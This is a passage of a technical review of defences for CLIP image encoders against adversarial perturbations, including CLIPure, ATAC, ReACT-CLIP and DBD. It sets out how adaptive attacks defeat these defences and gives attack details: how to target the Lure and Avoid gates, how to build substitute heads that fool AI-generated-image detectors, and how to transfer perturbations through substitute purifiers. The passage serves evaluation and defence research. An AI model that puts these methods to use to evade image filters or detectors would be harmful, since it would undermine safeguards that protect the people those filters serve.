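This supports a more modest case for DEFEAT. TeCoA may keep the disturbance small enough for the codebook to remove. Bhagwatkar and colleagues similarly argue that their own training does not need to remove small errors in the features, because nearby features map to the same codes. But they did not compare their trained encoders with and without quantisation, so the table does not show how much the codebook adds.

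An attacker can also avoid the quantiser. Another attack by Bhagwatkar and colleagues pushes the features as far as possible from their clean values before rounding, without using labels or the codebook. Against most of their classifiers, it did nearly as much damage as an attack on the complete system, though it was somewhat weaker at small budgets. The equivalent attack on DEFEAT would target the patch features that CLIP's encoder outputs. Every step up to that point is differentiable, so the attacker could compute gradients without PerturbShield's weights.

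For prompt tuning without a codebook, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy only modestly. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, robust accuracy at 4/255 on unseen classes fell from 9.83% to 8.56% for APT and from 14.98% to 12.19% for FAP. The paper's main comparison does not include DEFEAT. A similar drop would leave most of DEFEAT's lead intact, but its rounding step and averaged output are two additional reasons PGD might fail. Running AutoAttack on the complete system with a straight-through gradient would address both. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients and would therefore help check the straight-through approximation.

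## CLIPure, ATAC and ReACT-CLIP: correcting the final image embedding

Unlike DEFEAT, CLIPure, ATAC and ReACT-CLIP start from ordinary CLIP, train no network of their own, and change only the image encoder's final output vector. Their published robust accuracies are close to clean accuracy and sometimes above it, but most of these figures were measured against attackers who ignore the defence. When *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) included its own defence in the attack, the defence's average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 7.2%.

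### How CLIP reads the final embedding

CLIP turns the cosine similarities between the image embedding z and the class text vectors t_k into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(cos(z, t_k)/T) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, t_j)/T)

The temperature T is typically 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.26 and "cat" 0.24, the probability of "dog" is e² ≈ 7.4 times that of "cat".

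This classifier uses only the direction of an image's final embedding, which it compares with fixed text vectors. A defence can therefore correct that embedding alone, without backpropagating through the encoder or running adversarial training.

### CLIPure: moving towards likelier embeddings

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, a different team from the one behind NAP-Tuning, describe an attack as a process that carries clean samples step by step to attacked ones. Purification should run this process backwards. They define purification risk as the difference between the two processes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions, and derive a lower bound:

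risk ≥ ½σ²Δt · E‖∇log p(x_adv)‖² − KL(p_adv ‖ p_clean)

Here p is the likelihood of a sample among clean ones, and σ and Δt are the noise level and time step of the process. The bound is low if the likelihood changes smoothly around attacked samples and if attacked samples are easy to tell from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that CLIP's embedding space meets both conditions better than pixel space does. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the divergence between clean and attacked samples was at least several hundred times larger in CLIP's space than in pixel space. However, the risk can still be high when its lower bound is low.

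The method needs an estimate of how likely an embedding is, and there are two versions. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model from the image generator DALL-E 2, which learned to produce CLIP image embeddings from text. It adds noise ε to the embedding and asks the model for an estimate ε̂ of that noise. The better the estimate, the more familiar the embedding:

log p(z) ≈ −E‖ε̂ − ε‖²

CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It takes the text vector b of a blank template, "a photo of a .", and treats similarity to it as a stand-in for the log-likelihood:

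log p(z) ∝ cos(z, b)

Both versions then move the embedding uphill:

1. Scale z to a unit vector u.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to u.
3. Add η times this gradient to u and restore the original length.
4. After ten such steps, with η = 30, classify as usual.

The scaling is essential. When Zhang and colleagues updated the raw vector instead, they struggled to get robust accuracy on ImageNet above 10%.

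The next table gives percentage accuracy under the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, on 1,000 test images per dataset. DiffPure is the diffusion model that cleans pixels. The last column is the time per CIFAR-10 image relative to plain CLIP.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 95.2 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 | 1 |
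| DiffPure | 90.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 44.4 | 6,167 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 28 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 1.14 |

CLIPure-Cos, the simpler version, is better in every column. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the diffusion version does worse because it still depends on the length of the embedding, which CLIP ignores. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison reaches 59.6%. CLIPure does better still with larger encoders, reaching 79.3% with a vision transformer of 968 million weights. Across 13 other datasets at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos has about twice the average robust accuracy of FARE, a label-free method of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP.

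### What can a blank template repair?

The formula for CLIPure-Cos limits what it can do. The gradient of the similarity is b − cos(u, b)·u, so every step only mixes the current embedding with b. After any number of steps, the result has the form A·z + B·b, and class k gets the score

A(z · t_k) + B(b · t_k)

The second part is the same for every image. If A and B are positive, the correction amounts to a fixed preference for classes whose text lies close to the blank template. Suppose an attack makes CLIP rank "cat" above "dog" for a picture of a dog. The correction can reverse this only if the template is closer to "dog" than to "cat", and in that case it cannot reverse an attack that makes CLIP rank "dog" above "cat" for a picture of a cat.

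An accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with this if the attacks had reversed CLIP's ranking for most images. One possible explanation is that A is negative. If the similarity between u and b is 0.2, a single step of size 30, applied as printed, gives −5u + 30b, which reverses the sign of the image's contribution. After ten steps, the sign depends on the similarity at each step. The other possibility is that most of the attacks failed, and CLIP would have classified the images correctly without the defence. Running the same attacked images through undefended CLIP would show which explanation is right.

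The choice of attacks leaves the second possibility open. Zhang and colleagues call AutoAttack adaptive, but they ran only its gradient-based part and left out the gradient-free Square Attack. They also tried an attack that approximates difficult gradients and averages over random draws, but it was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 93.5% accuracy for CLIPure-Cos and 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff at the same budget. An attack that alters the image through a generative network, with no pixel budget, reduced accuracy to 70.8% for CLIPure-Cos and 63.7% for TeCoA.

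### ATAC: letting augmented copies vote on a direction

ATAC gets its direction from the image itself. Like PatchShift, it disrupts the attack's fit to exact pixel positions, in this case by flipping and rotating the image. The embeddings of the altered copies should then lie closer to the clean embedding than the attacked one does. ATAC works as follows:

1. Encode the image and five copies, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by ±15° and ±30°.
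2. Subtract the image's embedding z from each copy's embedding. This gives five drift vectors d_i, with average d̄.
3. Compute their agreement, τ = (1/5) Σ cos(d_i, d̄).
4. If τ is above 0.85, replace z with z + 7d̄ and scale it to unit length. Otherwise leave z unchanged.

The printed formula defines each drift vector the other way round, which would push the embedding away from the copies. That contradicts the reasoning behind the method, so it is probably a slip. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar correction in its defence, DBD, and moves the embedding towards the copies.

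An agreement of 0.85 is less strict than it looks because each drift vector is part of the average it is compared with. Five unrelated vectors of equal length would score 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and a score of 0.85 corresponds to an average pairwise cosine of about 0.65. At this threshold, the gate opens when the distance from the original embedding to the centre of its copies exceeds about 1.4 times the copies' typical spread. For a clean image, the copies scatter around the original, so the gate usually stays closed.

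Su and Balogh tested ATAC on 13 datasets with a ViT-B/32 and a ten-step PGD attack on plain CLIP at 4/255. TTC, one of the comparison methods, adds a counter-perturbation to the image to push its embedding away from where the attack left it. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each test image.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 35.6 | 8.5 |
| TTC | 58.7 | 19.7 |
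| R-TPT | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| ATAC | 60.2 | 80.9 |

ATAC takes 18 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 4 for plain CLIP and 916 for R-TPT.

Su and Balogh write that ATAC, which appeared in November 2025, is to their knowledge the first method to correct CLIP's image embeddings directly. But CLIPure came earlier, and they describe it in their own review of previous work as denoising CLIP embeddings directly in the latent space. Their claim therefore holds only if purification does not count as correction. AOM, another defence from 2025, had also moved embeddings towards an average over noisy copies.

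### Why attacked images score higher than clean ones

ATAC classifies 80.9% of attacked images correctly but only 60.2% of clean ones. On Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, its accuracy rises from 16.5% on clean images to 65.6% on attacked ones. As with the Robustness Feature Adapter, these figures cannot be robust accuracy in the strict sense.

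Su and Balogh's explanation is that the attack reveals the correct label. PGD uses that label to choose which score to lower, so it moves the embedding away from the correct class. The opposite direction then points towards that class, even if CLIP would have misclassified the clean photograph. The large step strengthens this effect. If d̄ has length 0.5, the correction has length 3.5, while the original embedding has length 1, so the prediction depends mostly on the drift and only slightly on the original embedding.

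The test varied how much the attack uses the label. The figures are averages over six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy is about 58%.

| Attack on plain CLIP | CLIP (%) | ATAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong prediction | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Pushes features away from the clean ones, no label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Aims at a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

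ATAC does best against the largest perturbation, which any human observer would notice. An attack that aims at a wrong class cuts its accuracy from 81.4% under ordinary PGD to 35.4%, even though the attacker knows nothing about the defence. The lower figure is still a real gain over plain CLIP, and it is the better measure of how ATAC performs against an uninformed attacker.

### ATAC under attacks designed for it

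Su and Balogh also designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC, both at 4/255. The first, Lure, raises the agreement so that the gate opens, and steers the corrected embedding towards a wrong class. The second, Avoid, fools plain CLIP while keeping the agreement low. Su and Balogh replaced the hard threshold with a steep but smooth one to get useful gradients.

On six datasets, partly different from those in the table above, ATAC's accuracy fell from 76.7% under ordinary PGD to 24.3% under Avoid and 7.2% under Lure. TTC's fell from 16.5% to 2.8% and 1.3% under similar attacks. Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness nontrivial and count the attack's longer running time as a further advantage, but 0.65 seconds per image would do little to deter an attacker.

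Even 7.2% may be too high, because the attacks ran for only ten steps and an attacker could try both on every image and keep whichever worked. The published attack procedure also contains the reversed sign. If the attack code had it too but the defence code did not, the attack was optimised against the wrong correction. The percentages are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests about 240 images per dataset, enough to establish a drop this large.

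The Avoid attack does worse than Lure because its two aims conflict. Pushing hard against the correct class makes the drift vectors agree, which Avoid is meant to prevent. Lure has no such conflict because it relies on the correction happening and only has to misdirect it.

### ReACT-CLIP: choosing the size of the correction

ATAC multiplies the average drift by seven whatever the attack. AOM and its successor DefendCLIP also fix their settings in advance. They encode several copies of the image with random noise of scale σ, average the results into an anchor, and move the embedding past it:

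corrected embedding = z + α(anchor − z)

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single setting suits every attack. Suppose a weak attack has moved one embedding by 1 unit and a strong attack has moved another by 4. A correction of 2 units overshoots the first clean embedding by 1 and stops 2 short of the second. In practice, the noise level σ largely controls how far the correction moves an embedding. Mild noise leaves a strong perturbation largely intact, so the anchor stays near the attacked embedding. Heavy noise breaks up the perturbation but also destroys useful detail in clean and weakly attacked images.

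ReACT-CLIP sets σ separately for each image. It adds weak noise (σ = 0.02) and stronger noise (σ = 0.05), measures how far each moves the embedding, and computes the relative increase:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

σ = 0.03 + 0.042r

For example, a clean image that drifts by 0.20 and 0.28 has an r of 0.4 and a σ of 0.047, while an attacked image that drifts by 0.16 and 0.56 has an r of 2.5 and a σ of 0.135. Malik and colleagues derived the two constants in the formula for σ from attacks on one dataset, Caltech256, by finding the best σ at four attack budgets and fitting a straight line to the results.

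A second rule decides whether to correct at all. The ratio r alone cannot separate clean images from weakly attacked ones, so ReACT-CLIP also measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred and recoloured. It measures this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence J, which is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. ReACT-CLIP applies the correction when r + J is at least 0.7. Using r + J instead of r alone raises the share of clean images left untouched from 74.2% to 95.4%, and the share of attacks detected at 1/255 from 85.2% to 93.2%. Both shares are calculated over images that plain CLIP classifies correctly.

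An image that passes the gate untouched needs four runs of the encoder, and one that needs correcting takes another ten for the anchor.

The next table gives average percentage accuracy on 12 datasets under ten-step PGD on plain CLIP.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
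| DefendCLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

At 24/255 and 32/255, beyond the calibrated range, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays about level while the other defences' accuracy keeps falling. On ImageNet and four variants, its accuracy under attack is 41% to 43% from 1/255 to 16/255, compared with 45.8% on clean images.

These figures are more modest than ATAC's because Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly and passed the rest to the defence unchanged. The defence therefore cannot use an attack to recover the correct label of an image CLIP got wrong, and robust accuracy stays below clean accuracy.

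Malik and colleagues credit the adaptive σ with a gain of 49.9 points at 16/255. But the fixed-σ version in that comparison has exactly DefendCLIP's scores, and DefendCLIP uses α = 1.2 while ReACT-CLIP uses α = 2.0, so part of the gain may come from the longer step. They say the adaptive σ makes a longer step safe, which could be checked by testing fixed σ with α = 2.0. Calibration on Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, is a smaller concern because accuracy under AutoAttack is 60.8% at 4/255 and 59.0% at 16/255 on nine datasets that exclude it.

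The flat row in the table is little evidence of robustness to strong attackers, because Malik and colleagues assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but does not know about the defence. Under that assumption, a larger perturbation budget mainly pushes the embedding farther in a direction optimised against plain CLIP. This also makes the attack easier to detect, and the gate catches every attack at 16/255.

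AutoAttack adds less than usual under this assumption. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far. The first attack fools plain CLIP on almost every image, which leaves very few for the other three. In tests of DBD, Liu and colleagues found the same average accuracy, 69.8%, under the full ensemble as under its first attack alone.

### Do attacked embeddings really react differently?

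ATAC, DBD and ReACT-CLIP all assume that an attacked embedding responds to augmentation or noise differently from a clean one. They use this response to detect an attack and to work out how to move the embedding back towards its clean position, though the evidence for detection is stronger.

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the ReACT-CLIP researchers, measured how far CLIP's embedding drifts as noise increases. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones, an effect that TTC already used for detection. Under stronger noise, the order reverses and attacked images drift much more. The same reversal appears with uniform and Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and for attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. ReACT-CLIP's ratio combines the drift under weak and strong noise, since an attack lowers d_low and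 raises d_high.

Their explanation is that an attack pushes the embedding into a small, fragile region away from the regions natural images occupy. Weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise pushes it out and back towards the clean embeddings. The embeddings of clean images stay within a much broader region and move less.

This pattern is useful for deciding when to correct. Malik and colleagues added a gate to existing defences, based on drift under strong noise. The average of clean and attacked accuracy over eight datasets rose from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.4% to 73.2% for AOM, mostly because fewer clean images were corrected unnecessarily.

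The pattern is clearest in the encoders that are easiest to attack. It largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, presumably because that training removes the fragile regions. A developer therefore cannot expect to add such a gate to a TeCoA encoder, like the one DEFEAT starts from, and get the protection of both the gate and adversarial training.

ATAC's performance also depends on the kind of change it makes to the image. When Su and Balogh replaced its flips and rotations with changes of brightness, contrast and colour, average accuracy under attack on five datasets fell from 76.6% to 2.7%. Malik and colleagues did see a separation with colour changes, but only strong ones, so those tested in ATAC may have been too mild to disrupt the attack.

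The best evidence about direction comes from DBD. It makes 31 altered copies of an image by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise, and keeps the 16 for which CLIP's prediction is most certain. If their drift vectors agree, it moves the embedding by 2.5 times the average drift. Liu and colleagues compared this direction with the direction from the attacked embedding to the clean embedding of the same image, and found a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 across five datasets.

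A correction in the right direction can still overshoot the clean embedding. Averaged over 15 datasets and three attack settings, accuracy is 34.8% when the embedding moves only as far as the average of the copies, and about 92% when it moves 2.5 times as far. If the copies have undone 60% of the distortion, the longer move covers 150% of it and ends well beyond the clean embedding. The wider margin helps a classifier, but it might not help a system that needs CLIP's original features.

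Like ATAC, DBD scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Liu and colleagues removed this gap by giving the attack CLIP's own prediction for the clean image instead of the true label. Accuracy under attack then averaged 66.8% across six datasets, just below plain CLIP's 67.5% on clean images. DBD had restored nearly all of CLIP's original predictions, presumably including the wrong ones.

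That attack still pushes the embedding away from the class CLIP first predicted, so the correction still points back towards that class. The attack that cut ATAC's accuracy to 35.4% pulls towards a chosen wrong class without using the original one. AutoAttack's targeted attack pushes away from the original class and pulls towards a wrong one, and DBD keeps 68.5% accuracy against it. This fits the idea that the correction direction is most reliable when the attack pushes away from a known class, although DBD also uses more copies than ATAC, and more varied ones.

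An attacker who includes DBD when computing the perturbation can reverse the direction. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy fell to 50.8% at 1/255 with a convolutional encoder and to 1.3% at 4/255 with a ViT-B/16. Plain CLIP classified 81% of the images from the ViT-B/16 attack correctly, so the correction itself produced most of the wrong answers.

The drift vectors of these images still agreed strongly, and about 81% of them exceeded DBD's threshold. Liu and colleagues conclude that such attacks remain detectable. If so, a system could refuse to classify the flagged images instead of correcting them. But this attacker had no reason to keep the agreement low. Su and Balogh's Avoid attack was designed to keep it low, and it reduced ATAC's accuracy to 24.3% on datasets where ATAC's clean accuracy is about 57%.

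## Attackers who know about the module, and what can be certified

ATAC lost most of its accuracy once the attacker took it into account, but attackers differ in how much they know about a defence. An attacker may know only the public backbone, may also know the module's design and train a copy of it, or may have all the weights of both the backbone and the module.

### What the backbone alone gives away

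Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, studied the first case with detectors of AI-generated pictures. Each detector has a frozen transformer and a small trained head that decides whether a picture is real or fake. The attacker has the transformer but not the head, and builds a substitute in two phases:

1. Train one linear layer on the transformer's image features and another on CLIP's text vectors for two sentences, one stating that the image is real and one that it is fake. Training pulls each picture's vector towards the true sentence and away from the false one.
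2. Run 14 steps of PGD at 8/255 to move a picture's vector from the true sentence towards the false one.

The next table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

| What the attack uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features only | 50 | 51 | 28 |
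| Backbone and a substitute linear layer | 83 | 84 | 49 |
| Backbone and the substitute with text | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| The real head (white-box PGD) | 100 | 100 | 62 |

Pushing the features away from their clean values, as in the first row, is inefficient because some of the change is in directions unrelated to whether a picture is real or fake. The substitute head gives the attacker the relevant direction and needs very little training data. With 100 real and 100 fake pictures, the attack on the CLIP detector still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Success fell to 85% when the attacker's training pictures came from a different source than the detector's, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the developer had augmented the detector's training pictures.

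Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to its stable features, but 14 attack steps may have been too few. The white-box attack also failed on 38% of pictures, whereas Belousov and colleagues, working on a different task, reduced a DINOv2 classifier to 0% accuracy with 50 steps and a smaller budget.

These detectors have no correction module. Unlike a hidden head, a hidden module changes the features, which is why the Robustness Feature Adapter kept 93.1% accuracy against PGD attacks computed on the backbone alone. But an attacker could use the same approach to train a substitute for the module. FeaturePurifier, for example, trains on a handful of normal images, and its training procedure is public.

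Such a copy might not match the original closely enough. Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks computed on an independently trained copy of a network are often weak, because networks that start from different random weights can differ greatly internally. With a frozen backbone, though, the copy and the original differ only in the module's weights.

### How to compute an attack on the whole system

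An attacker with every weight can send gradients through the module. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the corrected feature. Let J_f be the matrix of how much each encoder output changes with each pixel, and J_h the matrix of how much each corrected coordinate changes with each encoder output. The gradient at the pixels is

J_fᵀ J_hᵀ g

An attack that ignores the module leaves out J_h. For a residual module, J_h = I + J_Φ, and a module that works well has a J_Φ close to −I along the directions it has learned to correct. The attack then uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that the module undoes.

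Suppose the encoder's output has two coordinates. The correct class's lead falls by 1.0 for each unit of change in the first coordinate and by 0.5 for each unit in the second. The module removes 90% of any change in the first and none in the second, and the attacker can move the output by a distance of 1. An attacker who ignores the module chooses the change (0.89, 0.45), which the module reduces to (0.09, 0.45), and the lead falls by 0.31. An attacker who optimises through the module chooses (0.20, 0.98), and the lead falls by 0.51. If the clean lead is 0.4, only the second attack succeeds.

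Random steps need another adjustment. If a module draws random numbers r, each draw gives a different gradient, and a perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws at every attack step:

∇E[L_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L_{r_i}(x)

Randomness can also help the attacker directly. In one defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the class scores varied so much that the model misclassified an unchanged image in 5% to 10% of attempts. An attacker could keep submitting the same image until the model made a mistake.

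Some steps, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real step in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function for it when computing the gradient. The straight-through gradient used to train DEFEAT is the simplest version, which substitutes the identity.

The substitute an attacker uses to compute gradients has to resemble the real defence step. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that the identity function works well as a substitute for blurring and JPEG compression, because both return nearly the same picture they receive. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean picture, so the identity gives misleading gradients.

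Developers of diffusion purifiers often used this substitute anyway. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), backpropagating through many denoising steps can take an impractical amount of memory, so most earlier papers treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that AutoAttack fails on these purifiers because backpropagation takes too much memory, the purification is random, and gradients vanish or explode over many steps. DiffAttack saves memory by computing the gradient one segment at a time.

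### Signs of gradient masking

An attack can pass through the whole system and still fail because its gradients are uninformative. The case studies by Tramèr and colleagues suggest several warning signs:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack without gradients beats PGD | PGD has more information, so its gradients must be misleading |
| Random changes fool the model where PGD fails | PGD should find errors that are this common |
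| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget | The attacker could erase the whole picture |
| Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows | A larger budget allows every smaller perturbation too |
| The loss jumps up and down during the attack | The gradient does not predict the effect of a step |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The attack had not finished searching |

Some of these signs can also appear when an attack leaves the module out, as probably happened with NeuroShield-ViT. A developer who sees one should first check whether the attack included the module.

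The absence of the warning signs on this list is weak evidence that a defence is robust. One defence showed no clear warning signs, partly because its paper reported little beyond the detection rates, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke it.

### What happened when other researchers attacked the defences

Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke thirteen defences, two of which show how a developer's own test can be inadequate.

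The first, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss has many small jumps. The original paper reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or 50.0% when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, or 0.16% with adversarial training. The defence had therefore removed the robustness that adversarial training alone would have provided.

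The second, *The Odds are Odd*, rejects an image if its class scores change too much when noise is added. Its paper claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD gives the wrong class an unusually high score, which makes its images easy to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural image x_t of another class and minimised

‖s(x+δ) − s(x_t)‖²

where s is the vector of class scores. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images when it used one source of noise. Averaging the same loss over noise reduced detection to 0%.

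ReACT-CLIP's gate also relies on attacked images reacting unusually to noise. A similar test would use attacked images that match a natural image's embedding at both noise levels and its probabilities under small changes to the image.

The same caution applies to the adaptive tests of ATAC, FeaturePurifier and the Robustness Feature Adapter, because each module's developers designed them. These tests can show that a defence fails, as with ATAC, but a defence that survives its developers' attack may still fail against someone else's.

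In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined defences that run an optimisation for each image, as CLIPure does. None of the defences they tested was significantly more robust than a defence that does not adapt. Some weakened the model they were meant to protect, while also making it slower. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and recommend more thorough tests.

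DiffBreak, an attack on diffusion purification that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes broad, smooth changes that a denoiser is less likely to remove. It has no pixel budget and instead limits how different the picture looks according to a learned measure of similarity. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, in tests on 64 images. The CLIPure paper reported 71.3% accuracy for DiffPure on the same dataset at 8/255, but the two results are not directly comparable because the attacks have different limits and the systems differ. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that it reports is much more robust to DiffBreak.

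### One attack that works on many purifiers

Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret protects a classifier, using eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. The attacker knows the classifier but has no access to the purifier, so they compute the perturbation through a substitute, DDIM, which is a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified at 4/255. The first column, which has no attack, shows how many errors each purifier causes by itself.

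| Purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | DDIM with identity gradient | DDIM with its own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
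| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |
| Average | 7.3 | 16.5 | 47.6 | 79.5 |

With DiffPure, a classifier makes barely more errors than on clean images when the attacker ignores purification, but it misclassifies nearly two thirds of the images when the attacker computes perturbations through a different diffusion purifier. The substitute has to be strong enough, as perturbations computed through a mean filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Presumably they relied on fine patterns that a diffusion model removes.

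Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by measuring which parts of a purifier's output still respond to small changes in its input. These sensitive regions overlapped for every pair of purifiers, even those that work in completely different ways. Choosing a purifier at random from a secret collection would therefore give less protection than the size of the collection suggests.

They describe the same risk for adversarially trained networks, but the effect is much smaller so far. Attacks transferred between robust classifiers with different designs succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, was tested with SimCLIP, a robust version of the CLIP encoder. Perturbations computed with FARE, another robust version, fooled it on 11.6% of questions. Attacking SimCLIP directly succeeded on 12.8%, so knowing the exact encoder hardly helped.

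Wang and colleagues did not test modules that correct internal features. Two such modules on the same encoder could be even more alike than two purifiers, because they may learn to restore the same clean features. That similarity would matter for Robustness Tokens, which rely on secret tokens that the developer can vary.

### When is a secret module still useful?

Developers can reply that few attackers have full knowledge of the module. Developers can also encrypt its weights, limit the number of queries and replace it from time to time. A module that stops ready-made attacks on the public backbone may be worthwhile even if an expert could defeat it.

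This claim is about how much effort an attack takes, so supporting it requires measuring that effort. Useful measurements would include accuracy against an attacker who knows the design and trains several copies of the module, and the number of queries a gradient-free attack needs with and without the defence. The RayS results in the ADAPT experiments suggest that secrecy alone does not make gradient-free attacks difficult.

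The attacker's time also has to be compared with the defender's, because the defender must run the module on every image while the attacker works only on the images that matter to them. The attack by Wang and colleagues takes 2.3 minutes per image, which is slow for someone who wants to alter a million images but trivial for someone who needs to get one past a filter.

A developer who relies on replacing a module after a leak should show that perturbations made against the old module fail against the new one. The results for purifiers suggest that these perturbations may still work.

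### A guarantee for the features

Failed attacks do not prove that every attack would fail, however thorough the tests. A certificate is a proof that covers all perturbations up to a stated size, whatever the attacker knows. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends randomised smoothing to give such a guarantee for an encoder's features.

Their method averages the features of many noisy copies of an image instead of combining the answers. Let f(x) be the encoder's feature, scaled to length 1, and n random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. The smoothed encoder is

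f̂(x) = E[f(x+n)]

The guarantee depends on how well the original feature survives noise, which they measure with a score between 0 and 1:

S(x) = ½(1 + E[cos(f(x+n), f(x))])

For every perturbation δ with a Euclidean length of at most r, they prove that

cos(f̂(x+δ), f(x)) ≥ 2G(G⁻¹(S(x)) − r/σ) − 1

as long as the right-hand side is positive. G(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and G⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof works because the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked image form two overlapping clouds. If r is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that no average over them can change quickly.

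For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the clean feature has an average cosine similarity of 0.8 with its noisy versions, so S is 0.9. The similarity then cannot fall below 0.57 for perturbations of length 0.25, or below 0.22 for perturbations of length 0.5. More noise reduces r/σ, but it also damages the picture and lowers S.

Ordinary encoders handle this much noise badly. Xia and colleagues therefore add the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, a pair of modules placed around the frozen encoder. A U-Net with about 10 million weights removes noise from the image before it enters the encoder, and a residual module then corrects the remaining damage to the features. Both modules are trained to bring the features of noisy images close to those the original encoder produces for clean images. An extra loss term pushes the residual module's output toward zero when there is no noise.

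Training uses random noise and no attacks, so the booster cannot specialise in one attack the way the guided denoiser did. The training target is also right for purification, because the certificate measures similarity to the original encoder's clean features.

The next table gives the percentage of images with a certified similarity above 0.5, for σ = 0.5. The last column gives the average perturbation length up to which the certified similarity stays above 0.5. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are other encoders trained on images and text. The 2,500 test photographs come from the same 50 ImageNet classes as the training images.

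| Encoder | Booster | Length 0.125 | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 | Length 0.75 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 35.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.101 |
| CLIP | Yes | 99.5 | 94.3 | 37.2 | 0.8 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | No | 51.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 99.7 | 98.1 | 56.4 | 2.3 | 0.514 |
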